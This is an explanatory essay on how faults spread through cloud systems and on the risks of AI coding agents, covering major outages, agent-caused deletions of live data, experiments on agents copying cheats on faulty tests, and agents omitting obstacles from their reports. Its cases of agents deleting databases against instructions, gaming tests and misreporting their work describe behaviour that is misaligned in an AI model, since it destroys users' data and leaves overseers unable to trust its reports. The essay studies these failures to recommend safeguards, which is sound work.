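Suppose 12,000 online shops use the same payment library, and 600 of them install each new version every hour. If the library's maintainers notice a fault after five hours and withdraw the version at once, it has reached 600 × 5 = 3,000 shops. A staged release limited to 60 shops an hour would cut that to 300, as would an alarm that went off after half an hour.

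After 20 hours every shop has the fault, so detecting it later doesn't affect more shops. A latent fault usually spreads everywhere before anyone detects it. It may take a week to reach every machine and three months to become noticeable, so a staged release only delays its arrival.

The formula also assumes a steady speed. Failover and copying between agents can accelerate, because each newly affected machine or agent affects others.

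### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, couldn't open their mailboxes. Microsoft published a preliminary account on 15 November and a final one, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), on 20 November. The accounts describe a fault that spread twice, first as an ordinary update and then, months later, through failover.

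The update was a Windows fix that Microsoft installed in July on its gateway servers, through which users connect to Exchange Online and many other services. It passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. But it contained a fault in how the servers used *locks*, which stop two parts of a program from altering the same data at once. Under heavy load, too much work waited for the same lock, and the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. A staged release would have revealed the fault only if a stage had included a newer server under unusually heavy load.

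Two other conditions contributed to that load. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that about 15 hours before the outage, software had automatically moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Invented round numbers show why the servers failed only when these conditions coincided. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers, peak traffic is 6,000 requests a second, Teams adds another 600, and the fault locks up any server that receives more than 75:

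- With every server working and no Teams traffic, each receives 6,000 / 100 = 60.
- With the Teams traffic added, each receives 66.
- With 14 servers missing but no Teams traffic, each receives 6,000 / 86, or about 70.
- With 14 servers missing and the Teams traffic added, each receives 6,600 / 86, or about 77, and servers start to lock up.

Once ten more servers have failed, the remaining 76 receive about 87 each and soon fail too. A server without the fault might handle 77 easily. Microsoft likewise considers the three conditions normal, even in combination, and attributes the failure to the fault.

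The table gives the main events. *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams* (Millward, 2026) records the company's public statements on the first day, and most of the other times come from Office Watch.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Software moves Teams traffic onto the gateway |
| 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 17:54 | Microsoft first posts publicly about Exchange Online |
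| By about 18:20 | More than 80% of the servers have stopped responding |
| 18:48 | Microsoft starts spreading connections across its servers worldwide |
| 19:12 | Microsoft announces that it has paused all deployments |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start installing a repair |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | The outage ends |

The first public notice came 94 minutes after the outage began. By then failover had probably done most of the damage, though engineers may have known about the problem earlier. The barriers that should have kept the failure within one region didn't work, and the preliminary report gave no reason. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, also lists a failed containment system among the causes.

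Two sensible reactions probably achieved little. Spreading connections more widely relieves a busy region, but many of the machines receiving the extra traffic had the same fault. Pausing deployments stops a bad release that is still being rolled out, but this one had been in service since July.

The change was also too old to reverse quickly by the usual methods. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who explained the outage publicly, wrote that "our normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change" ("flighting" is Microsoft's term for staged release). Engineers had to find the fault, write an update that restored the old behaviour of that part of Windows, and restart each affected server before and after installing it. The first installations began 15 hours into the outage. By contrast, the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation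 (North America)* (2026) records a disruption in July that Microsoft resolved by reverting a recent networking change.

Restarting the servers didn't help for long. In ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), Lamanna explains that waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. In the invented gateway, 20 restarted servers could safely accept 20 × 75 = 1,500 requests a second, so the gateway would have to turn away more than three quarters of the traffic until more servers were ready. Microsoft eventually brought servers back in batches, starting with the Asia-Pacific region.

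Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive partly recovered before Exchange Online because they could move their traffic off the gateway. Exchange Online was too large to move. Microsoft put its outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes, though Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports losing service for nearly 18 hours.

Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that 15 guests were injured at a German theme-park hotel after the outage blocked chlorine alerts. No code review at Microsoft could have accounted for the hotel's alarm. The hotel could have protected its guests better with an alarm that didn't depend on one online service.

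Microsoft's explanation changed during its investigation. On 13 November, it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade that had caused trouble after a recent network change. In its preliminary report, it attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but in its final report it attributes it to planned maintenance. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that the final report replaces the preliminary one, and that some promised improvements run into 2027 or have no date yet.

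The part of the explanation that ruled out AI did not change. Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* quotes the first statement as calling the problem "not related to cyber or AI / agents", and the final report states, "This change was not caused by AI tooling." The outage is still evidence about how faults spread, because an AI-written fix with the same fault would have spread in the same way.

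### Automation that spread its own faults

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began without anyone submitting a change that day. According to Amazon's summary, the fault was in software that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and several copies of a second program carry out those plans. Amazon ran several copies so that the system would keep running if one failed.

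On the night of 19 October, Pacific time, one copy ran unusually slowly:

1. The slow copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in service, then took so long to apply it that the check went out of date.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in service.

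DynamoDB's address in Amazon's Northern Virginia region now pointed to no machines. The system also could not repair itself, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, which took about two and a half hours.

The effects lasted much longer. The service that rents out virtual machines had lost contact with many of its physical servers while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers tried to reconnect that their attempts timed out. Engineers had to limit incoming work, and customers could not start new machines normally until the following afternoon. Meanwhile, faulty health checks were removing working machines from Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic, until engineers turned off that automatic failover.

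By Google's account, its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 began with a new check in the system that decides whether each request is allowed. Engineers had released the check region by region from 29 May, but its code did not run until someone added a policy that needed it. The policy contained blank fields, which the code did not handle properly, so it crashed. Google copies this policy data worldwide within seconds, so the system crashed in every region.

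Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes, found the cause within ten, and finished turning off the faulty code about 40 minutes after the outage began. This was an excellent response, but the fault had reached every region before anyone could react. When settings spread in seconds, the only useful remedy is to copy them more slowly. Google promised to do that, even for data it normally wants to be identical everywhere at once.

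In Google's largest regions, restarting the system caused another surge because its many copies all requested the same data at once. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google had not taken the standard precaution of making each copy wait for a random and increasing time before trying again. In the Amazon, Google and Microsoft outages, machines or users returning at once caused a second wave of problems, so a rehearsal that tests only whether a rollback works can miss the harder part of recovery.

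A similar case at Microsoft was easier to undo. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, the service that directs web traffic to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) puts the outage at 15:45 to 00:05 UTC. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* explains that engineers blocked further configuration changes and, after about two hours, began restoring the last version known to work. They brought the service back in phases so that it wouldn't become overloaded again. Because they had a recent working version, they didn't have to diagnose every detail first, but recovery still took hours.

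The safeguards can also fail. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an older outage. An update was supposed to pass through five groups, beginning with one that held no customer data, but a bug in Microsoft's staged-release system sent it to all five at once. On 23 July 2026, according to Security Arsenal (2026), an automated maintenance system removed network routes from more of Microsoft's devices than intended. Messageware's *Microsoft 365 down* reports that this disconnected a data centre in the western United States from the company's global network and caused an outage of nearly five hours. A reviewer could have approved both planned actions and still missed what the automation would do with them. Teams that rely on release software should review changes to it at least as closely as changes to the product.

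### Agents that deleted live data

An agent with the right password can do serious damage without using any of these routes. Three well-known deletions affected far fewer people than the cloud outages, but the agent's role in them is much clearer.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, and the database held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. This account comes from his posts at the time, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion.

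The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent had been working on a routine task when it found the unrestricted Railway token. Railway, PocketOS's supplier, confirmed the deletion in its report.

DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, lost its course platform in early 2026 because of a missing file. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform. Claude had suggested keeping the two sites' infrastructure separate, but Grigorev wanted to share it to save a little money. He had also changed computers and left behind the *state file*, which records the live resources Terraform manages. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and created duplicates.

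Grigorev asked Claude to remove the duplicates and later supplied an archive containing the old state file. Claude started using that file and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in it, including the live course platform, with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic snapshots were lost too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database about a day later. Grigorev published the account himself and accepted much of the blame.

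| Case | Access the agent had | Time to delete | What came back | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The live database | Not reported | The records, through a rollback | The user; Replit acknowledged it |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole hosting account | Nine seconds | The database, with Railway's help | The founder and Railway |
| DataTalks.Club | Permission to run Terraform on the live account | Not reported; one command | The database, after about 24 hours | The founder |

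All three recovered their data, partly through luck. Lemkin ignored the agent's wrong statement about the rollback, while PocketOS and DataTalks.Club depended on copies that only their suppliers could restore. These cases are unlikely to be typical, because a founder who recovers a lost database has a good story to publish, while a company that loses one permanently may prefer to say nothing. People also rarely write about deletions that a permission check blocked.

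An alarm is little help when a deletion takes nine seconds. Written instructions failed at Replit, so the safeguard has to be outside the agent's control. Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared online storage and has turned on deletion protection. He also reads each plan and runs any destructive command himself.

### Cheating that spread between agents

The evidence that agents copy bad practice from one another comes mostly from experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments using six commercial models and 20,111 agents, a total that in some experiments counts the same agent once per round. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. It was told not to write code just to satisfy a test,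 and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An honest agent would therefore either fail the test or report it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' code. Vaid traced most of the increase to one line telling teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. In later rounds, agents could read a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

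A single example was often enough. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three of OpenAI's models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not apply to Anthropic's other models. Vaid tested none of them, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

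Rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there went on to cheat. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to have learned from the example both that cheating was allowed and how to do it, and a later rejection removes only the permission.

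Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One agent in each network always cheated, 64 always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later (from about 21 to 57 agents per network). Of the free agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

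Warnings worked much better when they came early. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached only 12%. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

These rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for ordinary software work, because every problem had a test that only a cheat could pass, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution, and more than three quarters of the agents used the same model. The cheating also didn't always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't, but new agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

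Still, a shared codebase resembles the labelled file in that everything in it has been accepted. If an agent merges a checkout that charges $45 just to satisfy a test, later agents may read it as an example of approved work. A team that finds such a shortcut should therefore remove it from the code, not just forbid it in future. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, much as StrongDM does with its scenarios. Vaid leaves to future research whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record stops the copying.

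### What would have stopped each case

No single safeguard would have worked in every case. The table gives the most plausible ones, judging from the published accounts:

| Case | Would probably have prevented or limited it | Wouldn't have helped much |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Load tests on the newest servers; working barriers between regions | Staged release; ordinary rollback |
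| Amazon, October 2025 | Checking a plan's age again at the moment of applying it; refusing to publish an empty list of addresses | Reviewing that day's changes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A feature switch for the new code; copying policies to one region first | Faster detection |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Copying the configuration to a few locations first | Rollback, which worked but took hours |
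| Replit | A separate database for development | Instructions to the agent |
| PocketOS | A token limited to the task; delayed deletion; separate backups | Monitoring |
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection; a person reading the list of resources before the command ran | Automatic snapshots |
| Vaid's teams of agents | Hidden tests; early warnings | Rejecting cheats but leaving them visible |

The cases best support the view that safety comes from limiting damage, but they also show how much that view depends on details. Staged release did not stop the faults at Microsoft and Google that appeared only under rare conditions, and failover made Microsoft's outage worse. A careful reviewer might have caught Google's fault by asking what the code would do with a blank field, and static analysis often finds that kind of mistake. A reviewer of Microsoft's July fix would have been much less likely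 to predict how it would behave on a server with more cores under a load that arrived three months later.

Public evidence linking large outages to AI-written code is weak. Microsoft has denied any link in the November case, and the Amazon and Google reports explain their faults without mentioning AI. The closest cases are some other Amazon incidents, but the company disputes press accounts of AI's role in them. Operators' reports seldom identify who or what wrote the faulty code, so a report that doesn't mention AI doesn't show that people wrote it. The deletions are better evidence of what agents can do, but there are few of them, and they mostly involve excessive permissions rather than faulty code that spread. Finding out whether AI-written changes cause more large failures than human ones would require operators to publish who or what wrote the faulty changes and what share of all their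 changes AI writes.

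## Whether operators still understand the systems they run

When an ordinary rollback can't undo a fault, engineers have to find its cause before they can repair it. In November, Microsoft's engineers took 15 hours to begin installing their repair. How long a diagnosis takes depends partly on what engineers already know about the system, and they may know very little about code that an agent wrote and nobody studied.

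### An outage at two in the morning

Suppose the online shop stops responding at 2 a.m. Nadia, the engineer on call, wakes to an alert that the order database has no free connections. The cause is payment code that an agent wrote in September. A colleague approved it without comment, and nobody on the team has read it closely.

Each order keeps a database connection open while the shop waits for the bank to confirm the payment. The bank normally responds in half a second, so two orders a second use 2 × 0.5 = 1 connection on average. Tonight the bank isn't responding. The agent's code makes up to five attempts and waits ten seconds for each, so each order keeps its connection for 50 seconds. Two orders a second would need 2 × 50 = 100 connections, but the database allows only 80, and they run out after 40 seconds.

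Many engineers would first try restarting the checkout servers, which would free the connections but could also make the shop charge some customers twice. The code keeps its list of attempted payments only in the servers' memory, so a restart would erase it, and the bank may have already taken some of those payments but failed to reply.

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and other operators, divided *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. Nadia reaches the first level when she reads the alert. She reaches the second when she realises the database is healthy and the payment code is using up its connections while waiting for the bank. To reach the third, she has to foresee that a restart could charge people twice.

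Monitoring software helps mostly with the first level. Nadia might reach the second by reading the code at 2 a.m., but she could easily miss the danger of restarting unless she already knew how the code keeps track of payments.

### Harder problems and less practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can leave people less able to handle a crisis. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of the rest. Operators then get less practice, even though taking over in an emergency requires more skill than usual.

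If agents deal with the shop's routine alerts, Nadia gets only the unusual ones. She may not have repaired the checkout herself for months, and Bainbridge notes that people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it. Nadia also starts without preparation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once decides with very little of that information.

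Asking Nadia to watch the system all day wouldn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can stay alert for rare events for only about half an hour. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious, because it keeps correcting for the early signs. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The shop's bank may have been dropping occasional requests for weeks while the agent's retries hid the problem. Coding agents may make hidden faults more common. LeadDev reports that GitClear found 47% more *error masking* in 2026, meaning code that never reports an error, however unlikely its input.

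Some of Bainbridge's argument concerns physical skills that software engineers don't need, such as timing an adjustment to a valve, but the points about diagnosis apply more directly. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Many engineers who supervise agents today similarly learned to debug by writing code themselves.

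### Knowledge that isn't in the code

Nadia can see from the code that it makes five attempts, but not why the agent chose five or whether another part of the shop depends on that number. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur calls this missing knowledge a *theory* of the program. He argued that the real purpose of programming is to build this theory and that the code is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program corresponds to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to change it.

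In one of Naur's two examples, a team with full documentation extended a compiler that another team had written. Several of the team's major design proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have spoiled the compiler's structure. The original team spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions.

The other example was a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories. Its fault-finders had worked with it full-time for several years, since it was being designed, and diagnosed problems almost entirely from what they knew and the annotated code. Customers' programmers had documentation and training but regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders could clear up easily.

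On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. The payment code has never been alive in this sense. Naur also says that nobody can recover a theory from documentation alone, which is hard to accept on the basis of two examples. Engineers do take over strangers' code, though it can be slow and they may misread the original intentions. Naur would often prefer to discard the old program and write a new one. Agents make rewriting much less work, but if an agent also writes the replacement, the team may understand it no better than the original.

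In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies how developers work, brought a related idea into the debate about AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes her three kinds of debt. *Technical debt* consists of shortcuts in the code, such as holding a database connection while waiting for a bank to respond. *Cognitive debt* is the loss of a team's shared understanding, much the same as comprehension debt. *Intent debt* is the lack of a record of what the software was meant to do and why.

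Intent debt and cognitive debt have different remedies. Saving the agent's instructions from September would reduce the shop's intent debt, but its cognitive debt would stay the same until somebody read them. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) adds that maintainers don't notice when this kind of knowledge is missing, and that its absence becomes a problem when something fails.

The amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of how well operators understand their systems. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that people can delegate heavily and still maintain their understanding by checking and explaining the results, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt of understanding. Nadia's team might understand 95% of the shop's code and still be helpless tonight if the fault is in the other 5%.

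### Experiments on understanding

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested whether people know less about code they have just written if AI helped them write it. Each of 69 participants, from undergraduates to professional developers, did one task with AI tools and another without, with up to 75 minutes for each. An OpenAI model then wrote technical questions about the code each person produced. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task but answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% without it.

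That looks like a small loss for so much extra work, though participants answered immediately, whereas Nadia has to deal with code from months ago. Those who used AI may also have had more code to answer questions about.

Anthropic ran a randomised trial of how 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. According to Osmani's *Comprehension Debt*, both groups took about the same time, but those with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on debugging, which Anthropic considers crucial for noticing when AI-written code is wrong.

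Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports averages of 65% to 86% for the styles of use that involved asking questions, and under 40% for those that left the writing or debugging to the AI. The participants chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect more curious engineers asking more questions.

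Coding agents leave less of the work to the user than chat assistants do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either an agent or a chatbot. The agent helped students finish the first version, but they understood their code less well and were not prepared to extend it without the agent. Students who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least. Students who used the agent preferred it even though they knew they understood less.

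Passing tests doesn't show understanding either. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), the best performer on a programming task passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

Oertel and colleagues' own experiment most closely resembles Nadia's situation because it included code that participants had never seen. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with a chat assistant. They then looked for small faults that the researchers had planted in both programs and in a third prepared by someone else.

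| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Lines marked as faulty that weren't | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The comparison isn't perfect, since the unseen programs contained five faults and the others four, but never having worked with the code made more difference than having had AI help with it. On-call engineers often have to fix code they have never worked with, whoever wrote it, because most teams divide up the work. Nadia can phone a colleague who wrote the code by hand, but if an agent wrote it and a colleague only glanced at it, there may be nobody on the team who knows it. The false alarms in the last column are also worrying, since an engineer who blames the wrong line during an outage may "repair" working code.

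With AI, participants spent about ten minutes less writing each program and about 30 seconds more on the later search. They would have to search the same program about 20 times to use up the time they saved. But time matters much more while the shop is closed than on an ordinary afternoon.

People are also poor judges of what they have missed. More than half of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave both programs the same score, and ten said they had checked the AI-written code only superficially. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that developers who read code with AI help misjudged how much mental effort they were using, and some read the AI's explanation instead of the code. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), an experiment with 11 people, participants read the code and asked how it worked when they used a chat assistant, but described what they wanted and checked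 the running app when they used an agent.

### Code that a stranger can maintain

The experiment *Echoes of AI*, by Borg and colleagues, gives a more reassuring result. It involved about 150 developers, according to *Ai improves productivity in the short term, without decreasing maintainability*, a note on a University of Gothenburg blog. One group added a feature to an existing program, some with AI and some without, and the AI users finished about 31% faster. Other developers then extended the group's work without AI, and Borg and colleagues saw no warning signs that the AI users' code was harder to maintain.

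This is consistent with the comprehension experiments. In the second stage, Borg and colleagues studied developers working with code they hadn't written, and found AI-assisted code about as workable as code written by hand. Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured what the code's author remembers, which a team loses even if the code is perfectly clear. Borg and colleagues also recommend research on cognitive debt.

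The participants in *Echoes of AI* also used assistants that predate the current generation of agents. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* compared agent-written and human-written code by having the same follow-up task done on each, and found that the agents' code consistently led to more trouble later. Which agent is used may matter as much as whether one is used at all. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests and followed the merged ones for 90 days. On several measures, the five agents in the study differed more from one another than from people.

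### What engineering leaders believe

Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies in July and August 2026. All of their companies develop critical software on complex codebases. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports the results:

- 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.
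- 93% said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem.
- They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it.
- They put their engineers' debugging time at an average of 16.9 hours a week, compared with 9.8 hours producing code.

Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging. The survey records what leaders believe, and few of them could have measured how much code their engineers fully understand, particularly when engineers can't judge this well. There is no comparable estimate for code that people wrote. Any large company that uses AI widely will have some incidents "linked" to it, even if AI makes failures no more likely. The survey is good evidence that managers of critical systems think understanding has fallen behind, which may influence their spending.

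### Keeping operators informed

A *change timeline* would show Nadia every recent change in one list, including code, configuration, feature switches and commands that agents ran on live systems. Changes cause most outages, so this is a sensible place to start. But if her company makes 200 changes a week, she would have about 29 from the past 24 hours to look through, and if it makes 2,000, she would have about 286.

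Linking alerts to changes shortens the list, since an alert could show only changes to the failing service and whatever it depends on. This works best for faults that appear soon after release. The shop's faulty code dates from September, and tonight's trigger was at the bank, so Nadia's list might contain nothing relevant. It could also lead her to blame the wrong change, much as Microsoft initially blamed a network upgrade for its November outage. The list could also include code that has just run for the first time, like the check that brought down Google's cloud two weeks after the check was released.

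A log of agents' actions is most useful if the system that carries out the commands writes it, because it then includes commands that the agent forgot or chose not to mention. But a complete log can run to thousands of lines, and it records what an agent did more reliably than why. If nobody pays attention to the log, it is no better than the plant operators' written readings.

Operators can get the practice they lack from rehearsed failures and hands-on work. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or using a simulator if that was impractical. The shop could disconnect its test system from a pretend bank and have Nadia restore the connection. No rehearsal can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Bainbridge also thought operators of the most reliable automated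 systems might need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

Rotating engineers through hands-on work needn't add much time. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment took about 1.7 times as long to write a program without AI. If a team's other work took similarly longer by hand, doing a tenth of it that way would increase the total time by about 7%. The hands-on work should include critical code such as payments, since practice on the help pages would be of little use to Nadia.

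Little of this has good evidence for AI-written software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collected remedies that practitioners have proposed, such as an agent that quizzes developers about generated code and blocks commits until they can explain it. But according to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. Change timelines, linked alerts and agent logs plausibly help, but apparently no controlled trials have measured their effect on operators' understanding.

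The best-tested remedy, requiring people to explain AI-generated code before they use it, comes from teaching. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compared two groups of beginners who had the same AI model and the same task, but only one group had to explain the code. Both groups' programs worked equally well at first. When the beginners later had to make a repair, roughly 38% of the group that had explained its code failed, compared with roughly 76% of the other group. The benefit could be much smaller for professionals, who already know much of what beginners learn by explaining.

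### Agents' reports on their own work

Most teams would find an agent's summary of the night's changes easier to read than a log, but the agent may leave out something important. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

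An omission like this could easily mislead an operator. Suppose an agent had to test the payment code against the bank's test service in September, found the service unavailable, and used a simple imitation that always responded immediately. If it reports only that "all payment tests pass", this is true, but Nadia has no reason to suspect that nobody tested the code with slow responses from the bank. An agent can also report something false, as Replit's did when it wrote that a rollback was impossible.

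A team can reduce the risk by having software compare the summary with the log. The software could check that the summary includes every failed command, skipped test and altered permission, and link each of its statements to the log entries that support it. This would catch the missing test service if the log recorded the failed connection. It wouldn't catch a mistaken explanation of why the agent did something, and a second AI that read only the summary wouldn't help.

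### Asking an AI when the need arises

One objection is that Nadia doesn't need to have studied the payment code, because she can ask an AI about it. The AI can read all the code and logs in minutes, and it is still available when engineers are on holiday or have left the company. Google already credits such tools with bringing incidents under control faster. If AI can explain the system whenever someone needs it, learning and remembering how it works could be wasted effort.

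*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that developers who couldn't follow AI-written code often gave its maintenance back to the AI. Practitioners rated this 53.9% effective, and the researchers note that it avoids the debt without repaying it, which leaves the team more dependent on AI. Teams can reasonably depend on tools that few of their members could repair, such as compilers, if those tools are reliable, but a diagnosis with an even chance of helping is far less reliable than a compiler.

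The AI may also understand less than its fluent answers suggest. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that coding agents can struggle to understand code. An AI also can't read reasons that nobody recorded, so intent debt limits its answers as well as Nadia's. If the shop and its AI service run on the same cloud, one outage might take down both.

Bainbridge argued that operators who follow a computer's advice, even good advice, react more slowly than those who can work out the steps themselves, and get no practice at working them out. Today's AI may be fast enough to make up for the delay, or could carry out the repair itself. But Nadia would still have to decide whether to accept a suggestion like "restart the checkout servers", and she can only judge it if she knows to ask what happens to the payments in progress.

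Testing this by taking AI away from half the engineers would be difficult and would miss the point. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI, which distorted the results. A better test would give everyone the best available AI and vary how much they already know:

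1. Choose AI-written services that are similar in size and importance, and randomly assign some of them to engineers who must explain each change and do regular hands-on work on the service. The other engineers work as usual.
2. After six months, cause unannounced failures in copies of the services, including old faults and some where the obvious repair would do more damage.
3. In some rehearsals, chosen at random, have the AI give a plausible but wrong diagnosis, or make it unavailable.
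4. Measure how long each engineer takes to restore the service, how much damage they do along the way, and how often they reject a wrong diagnosis.

The researchers would need about 82 rehearsals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% of failures handled correctly. If the engineers who had studied their services did no better, even when the AI was wrong or missing, the case for asking an AI would be strong. If they did better only when the AI was wrong or missing, a team could reserve close study for code where a wrong answer would do lasting damage, such as code that handles payments and stored orders.

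## Who answers for a change that no one read

Few teams can study every service closely, so some failures will come from changes that nobody read. Somebody still has to explain the failure, repair the damage and change how the team works. In early 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times argued in public about two sets of outages, and much of the argument was about whether to blame an AI tool, an engineer or the company.

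### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost the use of Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. Two months later, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

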